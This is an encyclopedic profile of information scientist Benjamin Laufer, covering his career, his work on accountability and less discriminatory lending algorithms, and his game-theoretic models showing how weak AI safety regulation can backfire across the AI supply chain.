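# Benjamin Laufer: career and research on algorithms, incentives and AI accountability

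## Education, posts and collaborators

Benjamin Laufer is an information scientist who studies how the firms and institutions that build artificial intelligence divide work, revenue and responsibility among themselves. He holds a Ph.D. in information science from Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, and is a Senior Applied Scientist at Microsoft. His Microsoft profile, which was online by September 2026, lists both the degree and the job. Many other pages are out of date, including those at Stanford Data Science and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which still describe him as a doctoral candidate.

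He was still one on 26 January 2026, when he gave a talk at the University of Chicago titled *AI Ecosystems* (2026). The talk, like most of his work, starts from the premise that an AI product is shaped by many parties rather than a single maker. One company trains a large model, a second adapts it to a task, a platform distributes the result, people use it, and a regulator may set rules for any of them. The product's safety and fairness depend on what all these parties do, and each has its own reasons for doing more or less. Laufer has studied this problem using philosophical and legal analysis, game theory (the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on the others' choices), and measurement, including a study of 1.86 million AI models that developers share online.

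### From Princeton to Microsoft

The dates below come from Laufer's January 2026 CV, apart from the completed doctorate and current post, which come from his Microsoft profile.

| Dates | Place | Degree or position |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Princeton University | B.S.E. in Operations Research and Financial Engineering |
| June 2017 – January 2018 | US Environmental Protection Agency, New York | Data science intern |
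| June – August 2018 | National Center for Access to Justice, New York | Arthur Liman research fellow |
| 2019–2021 | Lime, San Francisco | Data scientist |
| From 2021 | Cornell Tech, New York | Doctoral student; M.S. in 2024, Ph.D. by September 2026 |
| June – September 2024 | Microsoft Research, New York | Research intern |
| June – August 2025 | Northeastern University's Ethics Institute, Boston | Research intern |
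| By September 2026 | Microsoft | Senior Applied Scientist |

At Princeton, Laufer studied operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well, with minors in urban studies and environmental studies. He applied this mathematics to public problems in his student jobs. At the Environmental Protection Agency, he asked whether an algorithm could use public air-quality data and facilities' past performance to improve on the periodic or random selection of industrial sites for Clean Air Act inspections. He made this question the subject of his junior research paper.

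The next summer, Laufer held a Liman fellowship, a stipend for public-interest work. Bolton (2016), in *Program in Law and Public Affairs Announces 2016 Liman Fellows*, described an earlier Princeton group who would spend eight to ten weeks in internships for people and causes that might otherwise have no one to represent them. Laufer's host was the National Center for Access to Justice, which created the Justice Index, a rating of US states' civil legal systems. He studied how the ratings relate to a state's politics and income. His senior thesis, on feedback effects in criminal courts, won Princeton's urban studies thesis prize.

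Laufer started at Lime, which rents out shared scooters and bicycles, as a data analyst intern and left as a Data Scientist II. He forecast demand, built a tool that automated the analysis of the company's randomized experiments, and helped train and deploy a neural network that detects badly parked scooters in riders' photographs. He also worked on when and where to collect vehicles for charging. In a short note on his website, he estimates that this project improved the company's balance of revenue and task costs by 3.9%. In December 2020, while still at Lime, he presented a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on whether lower criminal-risk scores and fewer repeat offences are the right goals for an algorithm.

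He began his doctorate in 2021. His 2024 internship was with Microsoft Research's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, and he took a job at Microsoft within two years of it. The job is relevant to how one reads his later work, because he models how large AI firms respond to regulation and now works for one. The papers on his January 2026 CV predate the job, since the internship was the only Microsoft position he listed then.

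### Fellowships and awards

Laufer had already received corporate funding as a student through the LinkedIn–Bowers fellowship, which fully supported him for 2023–2024. The fellowship comes from a partnership between Cornell's computing college and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In 2022, he held a doctoral fellowship from the Digital Life Initiative, a Cornell Tech programme on ethics and politics in digital societies. Meta (2023) named him a finalist for its PhD fellowship in computational social science. He reports that more than 3,200 people applied that year.

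In 2025 he received a Seth Bonder Foundation award through the doctoral colloquium of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. He also received a small grant that year for work on the "AI ecosystem" from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that funds projects on AI and philosophy, and FIRE, a free-speech organization. Three university programmes named him a "rising star": Stanford's in management science and engineering (2024), Georgia Tech's in industrial engineering and related fields (2025), and one in data science run jointly by Chicago, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego (2025). Such programmes invite promising students to present their work to departments that might hire them, so selection reflects how those departments rated him rather than the merit of any particular result.

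### Fairness, fine-tuning and the supply chain

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether a statistical model, such as one a bank uses to score loan applicants, treats groups of people unequally, how to measure the gap, and what the bank could do about it. Measuring the gap is difficult because the result depends on the standard used. For example, a bank might approve 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default, with the same rates for two groups. If 80% of the first group would repay but only 50% of the second, the bank approves 76% of the first group and 55% of the second. The groups then have equal error rates but unequal approval rates, and someone has to choose which standard to apply because calculation alone can't settle it.

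Accountability is about who must explain a harmful decision based on a score, who must correct it, and who is owed the explanation. An applicant rejected by a bank may have trouble finding the person responsible. The bank may have bought its model from a vendor that built it on someone else's larger model, and each can blame the others.

Laufer published much of his early doctoral work at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). (ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Transparency here means, roughly, that outsiders can find out how a system works and why it decides as it does.) Research on these topics grew out of worry about the use of machine learning in decisions with serious social consequences. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) calls the conference the field's flagship and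 credits it with exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines. Laufer had two papers there in 2022 and one in 2023. He has since reviewed for the conference, but his later papers appeared mostly at the Web Conference, NeurIPS, and a symposium on computer science and law.

The object of study changed along with the venue. Early fairness research mostly concerned models built for one purpose, like the bank's. A general-purpose model, which many researchers call a foundation model, is a large AI model built for other people to adapt to many uses, a process called fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) breaks this process into steps: gathering and labeling data from the relevant domain, choosing and adjusting the base model, updating its parameters on the new data, then evaluating the result and refining it if necessary.

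Laufer had himself adapted a general model on a small scale. In 2020 he and six colleagues won Lime's company hackathon with software that detects whether a rider is wearing a helmet. They took YOLOv4, an existing model for finding objects in images, trained it further on photographs from Google, and built it into a version of Lime's app. It classified 97.55% of the images in a test set correctly, though that is weak evidence of how well it would handle a rider's own snapshot on a dark street. The division of work was typical. YOLOv4's developers had built the general ability to recognize objects, and Lime's team adapted it to detect helmets. If the detector had wrongly locked a rider out, it would not have been obvious whose mistake it was.

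Across the whole industry, the sequence of firms and people who build, adapt and sell an AI product is called the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) charts the connections between firms and sorts them by type. Nvidia has the most connections in computing power, with 451, followed by Google with 114. Google leads in data with 229. Microsoft is among the five best-connected firms in both categories, as well as in software, infrastructure, talent and safety. One of its links is a 25-year partnership with the consultancy Thoughtworks, which works with it on cloud, data and AI projects. "Chain" may be too neat a word for this, and Laufer usually prefers "ecosystem". Counting links also leaves out how much money or control each one involves, which is what matters most in his game-theoretic work.

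### Advisors and coauthors

Laufer's CV lists 15 papers from his Cornell years, all co-authored. The pattern of co-authors is regular enough to suggest what each one contributed, though joint papers do not show who had which idea.

Jon Kleinberg, one of Laufer's two doctoral advisors, is a professor of computer science and information science at Cornell who works on networks and algorithms. He co-wrote seven of the 15 papers, including nearly all of the game theory and the large measurement study, which treats AI models as a family tree and traces what each inherits from the model it came from. He and Laufer have also worked on a formal test of whether a language model obeys a rule. These papers all reduce a complicated situation to a structure that one can prove things about or count.

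Hoda Heidari, an assistant professor of ethics and computational technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, coauthored four of the seven papers Laufer wrote with Kleinberg. She was not his advisor, but she and Kleinberg are joint senior authors on *Fine-Tuning Games*, a credit that usually goes to the researchers who direct a project. Apart from the FAccT study, the papers with her all model one firm that builds a general technology and another that adapts it. The best known is probably *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which argues that weak safety rules aimed only at the adapting firm can leave the product less safe.

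Laufer's work on discrimination law involves different collaborators. Solon Barocas, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Manish Raghavan, a professor at MIT, are coauthors on three papers and on none of the others. The three papers concern what the law can require of a lender or employer whose model disadvantages one group, and in particular whether a less discriminatory algorithm was available, meaning an alternative that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity. Laufer, Barocas and Raghavan had a workshop paper on fair lending in 2023, the year before Laufer's Microsoft internship. By July 2024, midway through the internship, Laufer was lecturing at Cornell on whether one can find such an algorithm, and the main paper followed that December. Chris Hays joined them for a follow-up paper on the statistics of searching for one.

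Helen Nissenbaum, the other advisor, is a professor at Cornell Tech who works on the ethics of technology. Her best-known idea is contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, what a patient tells a doctor can appropriately be shared with a specialist but not an advertiser. Laufer applied the idea in a 2023 talk on "first-party surveillance". Nissenbaum co-wrote four of his papers, all from 2022 and 2023. Only one, on the strategic side of evaluating people, has both advisors as co-authors, along with Karen Levy. The other three contain his most philosophical published writing. They are about who should answer for harm when many people build a system, what moral choices an engineer makes by setting up a decision as an optimization problem, and what happens to trust when platforms take over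 deciding who hears what.

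## Conceptual and legal work on accountability and discrimination

In 1996, long before she advised Laufer, Helen Nissenbaum warned that as institutions handed decisions over to computers, people would suffer more harms for which nobody was held accountable. She named four barriers to accountability: the large number of people who build a system ("many hands"), the excuse that all software has bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and an industry that owns its products while refusing liability for them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, examined how machine learning had affected these barriers.

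### The four barriers to accountability

The paper combines two ideas of accountability. The first, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty. The second, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, is that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court or a regulator, that can demand an explanation and perhaps impose a penalty. Anyone designing such a relationship has to decide who is accountable to whom, for what and under which circumstances. Cooper and colleagues argue that each of the four barriers makes these questions harder to answer.

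In a version of the earlier loan example, the rejected applicant would have repaid. An AI company trained the base model used to score her, a vendor fine-tuned it, and the lender chose the cutoff.

A woman wrongly denied a loan can't easily tell whether the data vendor, the AI company or the lender made the mistake. The vendor may have used data with few people like her in it, the AI company may have failed to warn that its model was a poor fit for credit decisions, or the lender may have set the cutoff carelessly. Nissenbaum had already described this "problem of many hands" in ordinary software, where different teams write different parts. Machine learning makes it worse because a firm that reuses a pre-trained model also takes on the choices of everyone who built that model. Still, Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is a solvable technical problem.

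Suppose she does trace the error to the vendor. In 1996, a programmer who called a mistake an unavoidable bug was often dodging blame, but the vendor has a more plausible excuse, because every useful statistical model gets some people wrong. A model that scores 100% has probably memorized its training data. If the vendor promised 94% accuracy, it can count her among the other 6%. It can give the same excuse even if the real cause was negligence, such as failing to notice that borrowers had changed since it collected the data.

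The lender can blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet causes harm but intends nothing. With machine learning, the lender can make more respectable versions of this excuse. It can say that the model is performing within its stated error rate, which ignores that someone chose to accept that rate. It can also blame chance, because training involves randomness, and merely changing the order of the training examples can produce a model that behaves differently. In Laufer's later work on discrimination, this variability counts against the lender, which had a choice if retraining could have produced an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups.

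She may also find that nobody will let her check. The vendor can keep auditors out by claiming a trade secret, and it can use its terms of service to disclaim liability for whatever the lender does with the score. Cooper and colleagues describe a newer tactic, blaming the user, and give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot feature. In the lending case, the vendor would say that the tool was fine and the lender had misused it.

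Cooper and colleagues propose standards of care for everyone who builds or reuses a model, and audits at each stage of development instead of only at the end. They also favor strict liability for a range of harms that many parties contribute to, which means a party pays for a harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. A loan applicant harmed by an error would no longer have to work out which firm made it, and whoever was best placed to prevent the error would have a reason to take more care. It can be hard to decide who that is, because the AI company may be the only one able to fix a flaw in the base model, while only the lender sees the applicants. The paper doesn't settle this question, which matters because firms can shift safety work onto one another, as Laufer's game-theoretic papers later explore.

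An argument of this kind can show that an excuse fails. For example, a vendor may have been careless even if its model performed within its error rate. But the paper includes no count of cases, so it can't show how often applicants run into these barriers or whether strict liability would reduce wrongful refusals.

### Optimization and social trust

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum criticize a related excuse, that a decision must be right because it is optimal. Before anyone can optimize, somebody has to choose what to maximize, which options to consider and which constraints to respect. Any decision becomes optimal if the options are restricted enough. The paper lists six kinds of neglect, from leaving a value out to using the word "optimal" as a justification. It also matters whether a value is treated as an objective or a constraint.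 If a city makes a developer include a minimum number of rent-stabilized apartments, a developer that maximizes profit will tend to build exactly the minimum. In a medical example, an algorithm that assessed some 200 million Americans a year predicted their future costs instead of their needs, and so recommended care for too few Black patients. A critic could reply that people who decide without a formula also forget values and measure the wrong thing, and that a formula at least puts the goal in writing. The medical case supports this reply, because researchers found the bias partly by looking at the algorithm's objective. Laufer and his co-authors accept much of this. They don't claim that such choices always do harm, and they recommend documenting objectives so that outsiders can examine them. Their narrower claim that calling a decision optimal doesn't justify it seems right.

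In *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laufer and Nissenbaum argue that social media feeds do their worst damage by crowding out better ways of finding things out, and that false and hateful posts are a symptom of this. They call a process sound to the extent that it achieves its purpose. Rules on registration, polling and counting, for example, exist to establish who won an election, and people revise them when they fail. A Twitter feed exists to hold its user's attention, so someone who relies on hers to conclude that Donald Trump won in 2020 is using a process that shows her the truth only by accident. Deleting bad posts leaves that process in place. Dan Williams, in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, argues that America's difficulties in agreeing on facts have deeper causes than social media, which is a serious problem for the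 essay. If people had already lost faith in newspapers and election officials for other reasons, they may have turned to feeds as a result. Laufer and Nissenbaum offer no measurement that would distinguish between these explanations. They do respond to the charge that they are nostalgic for the old media gatekeepers, saying that they don't want to restore the power of a privileged few and that an algorithm can earn trust too.

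### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm

US discrimination law lets a rejected loan applicant challenge a lender's model without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. A claim of disparate treatment concerns intentional discrimination or the explicit use of a trait such as race. A claim of disparate impact concerns a neutral-looking policy with unequal results, and it has three steps. The applicant first shows a disparity, for example that the lender approves fewer women than men. The lender can then defend its model as necessary to a legitimate business goal, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, but it is unsettled how well that alternative must serve the lender's goal. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative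 in employment cases, while the federal employment regulator has suggested that a "comparably effective" one is enough.

The third step has become more important because of model multiplicity. Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but approve different people, and some of these models have smaller gaps between groups. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that the legal test is still hard to apply, partly because it is hard to define a less discriminatory algorithm.

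Suppose a court measures accuracy on the lender's data from before it launched its model, and disparity on the people who applied afterward. This split is sensible because the lender knows immediately whom it approved, but may wait years to learn who repays and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The applicant could then propose a rule that approves only the people in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, even though it is useless for lending.

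No court would accept such a rule, but no clear line separates it from an ordinary model that fits its training data too closely. Developers normally catch this problem by testing a model on data held back during training, but a court has no such data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no definition can rest on measured performance alone. They propose that an alternative should count if one can *reasonably project* that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to judge, for instance, whether a very complex model that outperforms the lender's simple one on past data would also do so on new applicants.

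Reasonableness also depends on what the lender could have known. A lender might pick one of two models that looked the same before launch, then find that the other looks better in later data. It seems unfair to use that data to decide whether the lender did wrong, but it would be odd to ignore it if the aim is to protect future applicants. The paper leaves courts to choose between these aims.

Lenders might also object that a smaller gap always costs accuracy. To test this, the paper scores a rule by the share of repayers it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves, where λ is the weight placed on bad loans. A rule with no gap in approval rates can match the lender's score if, and only if, that score is no higher than

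U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, with BR₁ higher than BR₂.

If the bank in the earlier example, whose two groups would repay at rates of 80% and 50%, has 100 people in each group and λ is 1, the threshold is about 0.77. The bank approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, which gives it a score of 0.70, so it can't claim that closing the gap must lower its score. Approving only 50 repayers from each group would eliminate the gap and score 0.77. A bank that approved 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters would score 0.90, and closing the gap would lower that score. However, the rule in this example requires knowing in advance who will repay. The theorem therefore refutes a particular excuse but doesn't provide a model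 that a bank could use, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge.

The last objection is that searching for a better alternative is too hard. The paper proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a lender with full information about the population, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But the difficulty lies in finding the very best answer. With the same full information, an efficient method can get as close to the best as one likes. If the law ignores tiny improvements, lenders can't rely much on the hardness result. Real lenders have only samples, though, and the proof doesn't show that the search is equally easy for them.

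Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search on two public datasets. They trained 10,000 versions of each kind of model, drew up to 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and tested it on another. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict who earns over $50,000, the disparity shrank for every type of model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, retraining on resampled data cut the disparity by about one percentage point and slightly improved the score. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the disparity fell by 1.7 points but the score got worse. On the German Credit dataset, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, they found no significant reduction.

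With the resampled random forests on the Adult dataset, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A lender searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so Laufer and colleagues warn against treating such a rejection as evidence of wrongdoing.

### When a lender can stop searching

If lenders should make a reasonable search, they need to know how much searching is enough. Regulators haven't given a consistent answer. In 2020 the federal housing department said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, and in 2023 it said that some added cost would not by itself rule an alternative out. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule for one part of the search, which is repeatedly retraining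 a model and keeping the version with the smallest gap between groups. Every candidate must first meet the lender's business needs, for instance by passing an accuracy threshold. The more usual approach is to maximize accuracy while limiting the gap.

Say that the smallest gap so far is u. The expected gain from training one more model is the chance that it beats u, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't exceed u, because the gap can't fall below zero. The chance of a new record is unknown, but it tends to fall as the lender trains more models. Hays and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chance of a new record after t models (for t above 1) never exceeds

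1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

The lender multiplies this bound by u and stops when the result falls below γ, the cost of training one more model divided by the value of a one-unit reduction in the gap. The bound holds for all t simultaneously, so the lender can check the results during the search without invalidating the guarantee. For example, with α at 0.05 and a best gap of 10 percentage points, the expected gain from another model is at most 0.74 points after 100 models and about 0.1 points after 1,000. The lender could show a court this figure as evidence that it had searched enough.

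The guarantee requires the lender to fix its training procedure in advance and draw each model independently, so it doesn't cover a lender that uses what it learns from early models to adjust later ones. The model with the smallest measured gap usually has a true gap that is a little larger, because chance lowered the measurement. Hays and colleagues assume that this difference doesn't, on average, shrink as the search finds models with smaller measured gaps. If it did, the true gains from searching could be larger than the measured ones.

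They tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, training about 4 million models at a computing cost of roughly $165. Models often differed by about 20% in their approval gaps but by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The stopping rule usually ran for tens of models longer than necessary because it relies on few assumptions. It performed worse on the mortgage data.

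A lender couldn't safely quote the figure of sixty in court, because these models learned from samples of 3,000 people, while credit companies often have records on hundreds of thousands or millions. Hays and colleagues expect retraining to bring smaller gains at that scale and to cost more. The bigger limitation is that the certificate covers only the chosen training procedure. A lender that retrains one narrow kind of model could honestly earn a certificate and still miss a much better model that uses different information about applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether any less discriminatory alternative exists, using a statistical test. The test starts from the hypothesis that none does, so failing to find evidence of one wouldn't prove that the lender's model is the best available.

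### Enforcement in 2026

All this is most useful if someone can hold a lender liable, and in consumer credit that became much less certain in 2026. On 22 April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had recently urged lenders to search for less discriminatory models, published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, notes that the bureau had never before said that the Act doesn't authorize disparate impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, traces the deleted provision to 1977 and connects its removal to an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to eliminate disparate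 impact from their rules and enforcement.

Two nonprofit groups and two companies sued over the revised ECOA rule in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the companies are BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to clients including financial institutions, and SolasAI, which develops software. Their involvement shows that firms had built a business on checking lenders' compliance. The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will run into January 2027.

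The CFPB rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states keeping strict rules. A national lender therefore still has reason to look for a less discriminatory mortgage model, though given the executive order, a challenge is more likely to come from a state or a private plaintiff than from a federal agency. In states without their own rules, lenders now have much less legal reason to look for less discriminatory models for car loans and credit cards, unless the courts reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

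## Game-theoretic models of AI development and regulation

A legal duty on one firm can change how other firms behave. If a lender has to check its scoring model for discrimination, the vendor that built the model may check it less carefully because the lender will check it anyway. Firms react to one another in this way before any harm occurs, whereas the problem of many hands is usually about assigning blame afterward. Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model these reactions as games in which each firm tries to maximize its profit and knows that the others do too.

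### Sharing revenue and work

In *Fine-Tuning Games*, which appeared at the Web Conference in 2024, Laufer and colleagues describe a game between two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a domain specialist adapts it for one market. They first bargain over δ, the fraction of revenue that goes to the generalist. The generalist then brings the model to performance level α₀, and the specialist raises it to α₁. The product earns revenue r(α₁), and each firm's utility is its share of that revenue minus its own costs:

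U_G = δr(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

U_D = (1 − δ)r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

Here φ₀ is the cost of building the general model and φ₁ is the cost of improving it from α₀ to α₁. If the firms can't agree on a split, both get nothing.

Solving such a game means working backward from the last move, which the specialist makes. The specialist improves the model until further improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The generalist foresees this when it invests, and both firms foresee both decisions when they bargain. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every firm's choice is best at every stage.

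For example, suppose revenue equals performance and costs are quadratic, so each improvement costs more than the one before. The generalist pays c₀α₀² and the specialist pays c₁(α₁ − α₀)². If c₀ is 2 and c₁ is 1, the generalist raises performance to δ/4, the specialist adds (1 − δ)/2, and the generalist's profit is δ/2 − 3δ²/8.

Even a generalist that could dictate the split would earn more by sharing revenue with the specialist. It would take two-thirds of the revenue and earn 1/6. If it took everything, it would earn only 1/8, because the specialist would have no reason to improve the model and performance would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. It would also earn 1/8 with a one-third share.

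The specialist would prefer to keep all the revenue, which would earn it 1/4. When the generalist's share is between zero and two-thirds, any change that helps one firm hurts the other. Above two-thirds, reducing the generalist's share would help both. Laufer and colleagues prove that the sensible bargains always lie between the two firms' favorite splits, provided that each firm's profit has a single peak as δ varies and that both do better than with no deal. The split they reach within that range depends on how they bargain. In the example, maximizing total profit gives the generalist a third of the revenue, while maximizing the smaller of the two profits gives it about 42%.

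The paper also sorts specialists into contributors, who improve the model before selling it; free-riders, who sell it as it is; and abstainers, who stay out of the market. The specialist in the example contributes whenever it gets any revenue, because its first small improvement costs almost nothing. A specialist free-rides if even the first improvement would cost more than it brings in, and abstains if it would lose money either way. For a broad class of games, one can predict a specialist's choice without a full account of its business. Its costs and revenue at the starting point, and how fast they change there, are enough, though firms rarely publish these figures.

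### How a safety floor can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in PNAS in July 2026, adds safety to the game. Laufer and colleagues define safety as spending that reduces the probability or severity of harm, such as filters on a model's output. Before either firm invests, a regulator announces two minimum safety levels, θ_G for the model when it leaves the generalist and θ_D for the finished product. Colorado's AI Act, the EU AI Act and California's failed Senate Bill 1047 all distinguish in some way between firms that develop base models and firms further down the chain.

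The simplest version leaves performance out. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, the firms split revenue equally, and a firm pays x² to add x units of safety. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25 units, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The product already meets this floor, but the rule allows the generalist to stop investing in safety. Before the rule, a specialist that received a model with no safety work would have added only 0.25. Now it must add 0.49 or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The generalist saves its costs and earns 0.245. The generalist has cut its safety work by 0.25 while the specialist has added only 0.24 more, so the product's safety falls to 0.49.

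The generalist gains from this when the floor is above 0.375, because half the floor is then more than the 0.1875 it earned before. Lower floors change nothing, and floors of 0.5 or more can't backfire because a product that meets them is at least as safe as before. A floor therefore backfires only between 0.375 and 0.5, and it reduces safety by at most about a quarter. If the generalist received 20% of revenue instead of half, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire, and safety would fall by at most 10%.

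The problem remains even if the firms renegotiate their split once they learn of the rule. In an early version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose δ to maximize their total profit under the 0.49 floor. The generalist's share rises to about 88%, each firm does half the safety work, and the specialist earns nothing. The product's safety is still 0.49. In the PNAS version, they simulate 49,686 games in which firms also invest in performance, and find that regulation can backfire under three ways of bargaining. They describe the harmful range as narrow and the effects on safety as modest.

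### Regulation as a commitment device

Other floors do much better. The table gives the results for the safety-only example with an equal revenue split, calculated with the formulas from the early version.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist only, floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
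| Specialist only, floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist only, floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Both, θ_G = 0.5 and θ_D = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors on both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more than it would with no rule. Both firms prefer this outcome, but they need a regulator to reach it because a mutual promise to add 0.5 each would not hold. Once the generalist had added its 0.5, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That would leave the generalist with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The generalist foresees this and does not invest the 0.5.

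This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's self-interest leaves both worse off. Regulation can serve as a commitment device by making the specialist's promise credible. In principle, both firms would favor such a rule, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some AI companies have publicly called for regulation. But companies may also want rules that burden their competitors, and a model with one firm at each stage can't be used to distinguish between these motives.

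In the third row of the table, a floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces as much safety as floors on both firms, which complicates the argument for regulating both. The generalist invests just enough to keep the specialist from quitting, and the specialist earns nothing. In this example, a strong enough downstream rule works on its own, and the advantage of adding an upstream floor is that it divides the work and the profit more evenly. That could still matter for safety in practice, because a specialist with no profit would leave if its costs turned out slightly higher than expected.

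### The two theorems

The PNAS version proves that these effects extend well beyond one set of numbers. Its two theorems concern games in which one generalist and one specialist invest in both performance and safety. They assume quadratic costs, revenue that rises in proportion to both qualities, and a fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. They also limit how much work on one quality can raise the cost of work on the other. For each firm, let c_αα and c_ββ be the cost coefficients for performance and safety, c_αβ the interaction between them, and r_α and r_β the revenue from a unit of each. The backfiring theorem requires that

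c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β/r_α, c_ββ r_α/r_β).

Under this condition, both firms would invest in both qualities without any rule. It holds if the two kinds of work have independent costs, if each makes the other cheaper, or if they interfere only mildly with each other. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every such game, some safety floor that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. The published statement places this floor just below the generalist's safety investment, apparently by mistake. In the example, that would be just below 0.25, where a floor has no effect. The proof in Laufer and colleagues' June 2025 preprint instead places it just below the safety of the finished product.

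The second theorem applies the same limit to the absolute value of c_αβ, so it excludes some games in which safety and performance work make each other much cheaper. It shows that the regulator can raise safety and both firms' profits by setting θ_G slightly above the generalist's unregulated investment, by an amount ε, and θ_D above the product's unregulated safety by 2ε. The table's floors of 0.5 and 1 follow this rule with ε = 0.25, the value that maximizes each firm's gain of ε/2 − ε² in that example. The gain falls to zero at floors of 0.75 and 1.5, and higher floors leave the firms with lower profits than they would have without regulation.

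### The public argument

In a July 2026 op-ed in Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer argues that policymakers should consider what every firm in an AI supply chain contributes, instead of looking for the single firm best placed to prevent harm. He asks readers to imagine a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but exempts their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing the restaurants will inspect everything. His AI example is a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarize doctors' notes.

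Laufer also warns that the model is "not a measure of any existing law" and can't show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The theorem proves that a harmful floor exists but doesn't estimate how likely a real legislature is to choose one.

Press coverage tended to make the result sound broader. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* opens by reporting that weak AI regulation can produce worse safety outcomes than no regulation. The word "can" keeps this accurate, but the sentence leaves out which firm the rule targets, and in the model a floor on the generalist alone never backfires. The word "weak" is also misleading without its definition, a floor at or below the level firms would reach anyway. Most people would also call a rule weak if it demanded slightly more than firms already do, and in the safety-only example such a rule makes the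 product safer. Still, a legislature could plausibly land in the harmful range by writing current practice into law for application developers, with a little slack to avoid complaints.

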